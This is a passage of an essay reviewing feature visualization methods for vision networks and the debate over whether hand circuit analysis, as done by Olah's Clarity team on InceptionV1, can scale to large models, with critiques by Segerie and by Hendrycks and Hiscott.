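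Fel and colleagues cite the criticism by Geirhos and colleagues but do not report the similarity check. They measured how far visualizations are from photographs of the same category in the network's intermediate layers, and MACO images were closer than those of the 2017 method in all three networks tested. They did not make the same comparison with photographs of other categories, so this result cannot establish whether MACO images would pass the similarity check. They also warn that a realistic image does not necessarily explain what a network does, since an image may have to look unnatural to reveal that the network relies on something it shouldn't.

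*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until the activations it produces in several layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of real images, such as the image patches that most activate a unit. It does this instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For units inside the network, it also weights these activations by how much they contribute to the unit, so that grass behind a bird does not appear in the image for a beak detector.

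The 58 participants in one study rated VITAL images higher than images from the older methods, and described them more accurately in their own words. A second study, with 42 participants, used the task with covered photographs. For nine units inside ResNet-50, participants were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 method. Again, no group saw photographs as reference images.

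The older methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because an image that fails to activate its unit strongly is a poor example of activation maximization. When Görgün and colleagues tested 90 units inside ResNet-50, the images from MACO and the 2017 method activated the units less, on average, than the units' top photographs did. Borowski and colleagues had found the opposite in InceptionV1.

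Görgün and colleagues do not report the similarity check either. VITAL would probably do well on it, but a good result would be weaker evidence than usual, because the method works by making activations resemble those of photographs. A synthetic image that copies the statistics of real images can also copy their coincidences, such as cows appearing on grass, and VITAL relies on its relevance estimates to remove them.

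A 2026 method goes further towards realism. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that has learned what photographs look like. They steer it towards images that activate a chosen feature, and sample from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how probable the image x is as a natural image, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. The result is a range of plausible images instead of a single extreme one. They applied it to features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated the images for 100 features on a scale from 1 to 4, according to how clearly they showed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92.

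These ratings measure image clarity, and a clear image can still misrepresent the feature. The main experiments of Zhou and colleagues compare methods at similar activation levels but omit the similarity check. Their method also raises the old concern that part of the image comes from the generator. They acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images may hide unnatural-looking evidence that the model uses.

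## Can circuits be analysed by hand in large networks?

Geirhos and colleagues advise treating a synthetic image as a hypothesis and testing it, which takes far more work than looking at the image. The Clarity team did much of its testing by hand. In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues asked what they would find if they were "willing to spend thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections", and reported spending thousands of hours on individual units.

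In a 2020 talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with roughly 80 per cent coverage in early vision, the team's name for the first five layers. Those layers contain 1,056 units, which suggests about 850 well-understood units there and about 2,150 among the nearly 9,000 in later layers, or roughly a quarter. The team had started with the early layers, partly because they are easier, so the difference also reflects where it put its effort. Even within early vision, the team gave some units an entire article and others a few minutes.

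Olah wrote in his slides that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network". He proposed fully understanding a single network as a challenge for the field, and listed scaling circuit analysis to very large models as an open question.

### What one thorough analysis took

The team's most complete analysis covered the circuit behind the ten curve detectors. It has around 50,000 parameters, less than 1 per cent of InceptionV1's 6.8 million. In 2021, Olah said in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that this was probably the size of the largest circuit that researchers had understood really carefully.

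The circuit detects curves in stages. Units near the input respond to short edges at particular angles. Later units combine these edges into line fragments, then lines and small curves, and finally full curves.

To check this account, Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial units across five layers, and Cammarata extended the work for *Curve Circuits*. The test is demanding because someone who had misread the original weights would probably have produced units that behave differently. The artificial units match the originals on drawings of curves but handle varied colours and textures less well. The match is therefore better evidence about how the network detects clean curves than about everything these units do with photographs.

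Curves were also a favourable case. *Curve Detectors* explains that curve detectors are only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which most researchers already accepted, and that artificial curves are easy to generate for experiments. A sceptic could add that people know how to write a program that finds curves, so the team had a good idea of what to look for.

Hand analysis can reveal unfamiliar features, at least in layers close to the input. The team's best example is the high-low frequency detectors, early units that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine texture. These units help to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team had not expected them and was confused by them at first.

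### The scaling objection

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Olah for 80,000 Hours, suggested that people might understand every small circuit they look at and still never analyse a meaningful fraction of a large network. Olah called this "a very reasonable concern" and the main downside of circuits.

Later critics have made the objection more strongly, though mostly about later work. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticises interpretability work on models like GPT and explicitly excludes work on small models. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, criticise more than a decade of research and conclude that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Feature visualization is one of their examples, but most of the others are methods the Clarity team did not use.

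The objection is that effort grows with the size of the network, polysemantic units multiply the cases to consider, findings may not transfer to other networks, and a list of small circuits may not explain a network's behaviour.

### Effort and repetition

Nobody seems to have measured how the hours of analysis grow with the number of units or connections, and the nearest evidence comes from single cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 DeepMind analysis of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Careful work on a large model can therefore be slow and incomplete, though one case is not enough to tell how quickly the hours grow with the size of the network.

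Olah compared his 50,000 parameters with the hundreds of billions in the largest language models of 2021, a gap of at least two million times. He was still optimistic, partly because networks contain recurring patterns, which he called motifs. The most useful motif so far was equivariance, in which a network contains many transformed copies of the same feature, such as curve detectors at different angles. An analyst who understands one copy largely understands the rest. Olah estimated that this had made the curve circuit 50 times simpler.

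That is a large saving, but the team already relied on it to understand the 50,000 parameters. If a language model contained just as much repetition, and each parameter took as much work, the gap would still be a factor of two million. To narrow it, larger networks would have to contain more repetition, or new kinds of it. Rotation is also a natural motif for images, and it is not obvious what would play the same role in text.

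Olah also suggested employing more people. He thought that having 1,000 people systematically audit neural networks "doesn't seem entirely crazy" if society depended on them in high-stakes settings. He counted about ten researchers working on circuits in his 2020 slides, so this would be a hundredfold increase. Wiblin raised the possibility of 100,000 people, a ten-thousandfold increase. Neither would be enough if the work per parameter stayed constant, although auditing selected parts would take far fewer people than analysing everything.

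He also hoped that stronger models would have clearer features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later found that larger vision models did not have clearer units, but they tested only single units. Features spread over several units could still become clearer with size.

### Polysemantic units

The team's example is simple arithmetic: if two units have five meanings each, the single connection between them combines 25 connections between meanings. It was unknown how often analysts would face this problem. Olah's slides list two related open questions: how common such polysemantic units are, and whether some features stay hidden because they are always small parts of many units.

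Segerie argues that if superposition spreads features over several units, checking the units one at a time is not enough. An analyst would have to check every set of units, or every direction in a layer's activations, which he calls "totally computationally intractable".

That is true of a search through every possibility, but sparse autoencoders make one unnecessary. In InceptionV1's early layers, they have revealed additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the original family. Segerie has since written that the success of sparse autoencoders surprised him and that he had been too confident. He still doubts that they can give a complete inventory, because they capture only part of a model's activity and miss much of what it can do.

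Circuits can still be hard to read when their features are cleaner. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) points out that such a feature typically combines a very large number of units, each with its own nonlinearity (a step such as setting negative values to zero). Tracing how one feature affects another can therefore produce "intractably large circuits". The paper proposes replacing part of the network with a transcoder, which learns to produce the same outputs using only a few active features at a time, making the connections between features easier to follow.

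In 2025 Anthropic used a related kind of substitute to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a language model responds to a particular prompt. Goodfire tried to reproduce the method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. Its best substitute got the next token (a word or part of a word) right 59 per cent of the time, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results.

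Someone who reads a circuit in a substitute network must also show that the original network works the same way. If the substitute often gives the wrong output, it must be leaving something out, and even when its output is correct, it may have computed it differently from the original. The Clarity team largely avoided this difficulty because it read weights from InceptionV1 itself, though with some simplifications, such as ignoring one nonlinearity when it multiplied two sets of weights together.

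Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features from sparse autoencoders. They used this finding to build an automated method for tracing circuits through neurons. This is encouraging for the team's original approach, because it suggests that analysts may not always need to replace neurons with other units to get a manageable circuit. But a circuit can involve few neurons even if each has several meanings, so the finding does not solve the problem that one connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections.

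### Other networks

Olah and colleagues accepted that if universality was mostly false, the field would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They did not know whether the few features they had found in several vision models were typical.

The evidence since then is mixed. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the early layers of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, closely resemble those of other vision models, but that its later layers were unlike anything the team had seen. One unit responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the written names of yellow things, such as "lemon". Olah also notes in his slides that some networks trained to play Atari games seem to learn few meaningful features. An analyst could therefore probably reuse a good deal of what the team learned about early vision, but much less of what it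 learned about deeper layers.

The Pythia family of language models provides more systematic evidence. The circuits for several simple tasks stay consistent over the course of training and across models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models share a design and training data, so this is a limited test of universality, but it suggests that studying a small model can help researchers understand a larger one in the same family.

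In his talk, Olah also proposed studying the "diffs" between networks, much as a programmer reviews only the lines changed since the last version. Gabriel Goh, a member of the team, had unpublished work on this. Studying diffs would make successive models less work to analyse, provided that someone already understood the first one.

### From circuits to behaviour

Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this because they regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce patterns not present in any single part. They argue that researchers should study AI from the top down, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following molecules.

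They also argue that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been much smaller. This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but it works less well against the Clarity team, whose goal was something like source code. Programmers maintain programs far too long to remember, because they can read one part at a time.

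Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. But rules that are hard to invent may be easier to recognise once a network has learned them, as the high-low frequency detectors suggest.

Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases, that simplified explanations leave these cases out, and that they are often the dangerous ones. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Leaving such weights unexplained may be harmless in one circuit, but neither side has measured whether it stays harmless when thousands of incomplete explanations are combined.

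Segerie also thinks a list of parts will not be enough, but for a different reason. A unit that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that simply recognises guns, and he thinks the properties that matter are high-level abilities, such as hacking. He adds that existing analyses explain little. A well-known study of the language model GPT-2 Small traced why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" in certain sentences, but not why those two names are the candidates in the first place. Researchers studying a model with only two layers could account for 86 per cent of its performance on the chosen measure after refining their hypothesis four times. Both examples involve language models, and they suggest that analysis by hand is difficult without showing that it is impossible.

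Olah answered this part of the objection by looking for structure at a larger scale. He had noticed clusters of units with similar roles, and regions where the weights follow a systematic pattern, which he compared to tissues in the body. A doctor who knows that the problem is in the heart does not have to examine the foot. Similarly, if researchers could find the part of a language model that handles social reasoning, they could check it closely for signs of manipulation without examining the part that recognises fruit. Circuits would then serve as a foundation, like axioms in mathematics, for checking claims about the larger structures.

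This is probably the strongest reply to the scaling objection, because it does not require anyone to read the whole network. In 2021 it was still a plan, however. It also assumes that the behaviour of interest is concentrated in a part that researchers can find, but Segerie argues that dangerous behaviour may arise from many harmless parts working together.

Olah told 80,000 Hours that it would still help to understand only one slice of a model, or to catch problems only some of the time, since developers could then start again before deploying a dangerous system. The scaling objection is much weaker against these aims, though achieving them would provide much less assurance than complete understanding. Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie's post, objected to judging new research by its foreseeable uses at all, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine in advance. His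 argument supports continuing to fund the research, but it gives no reason to expect hand analysis to scale.

### Automation

In 2021 Olah considered automation "a good fallback" but not his favourite option, partly because he liked the idea of people understanding things for themselves. He also worried that proposals for automation could fail in many ways, because they combined immature ideas about circuits with immature ideas about AI alignment. He later gave automation more weight, and Segerie quotes him as writing that interpretability "may need to rely on AI automation".

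By 2023, researchers had automated parts of the work with a program that searches a language model for the connections that matter in a chosen task. In GPT-2 Small, all the attention heads (components that move information between words) that the program recovered belonged to the circuit people had previously found by hand. This kind of automation saves a great deal of searching, but people still have to choose the task, prepare the examples and work out what each component does.

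Programs can also label units automatically, and researchers have tried this on vision models several times. Segerie acknowledges these efforts but argues that they have not changed how anyone makes vision systems safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline when DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' messages. These objections concern the usefulness of the results, so they would still apply even if automation solved the problem of scale.

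Some interpretability researchers now partly agree. By 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability work, had moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. The pragmatic programme associated with him would choose methods by how well they perform on tasks relevant to safety. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods would then have to compete with less resource-intensive methods that ignore a model's internals, so work would survive by scoring well, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. Olah and colleagues made much the same complaint about evaluations of usefulness in 2020.
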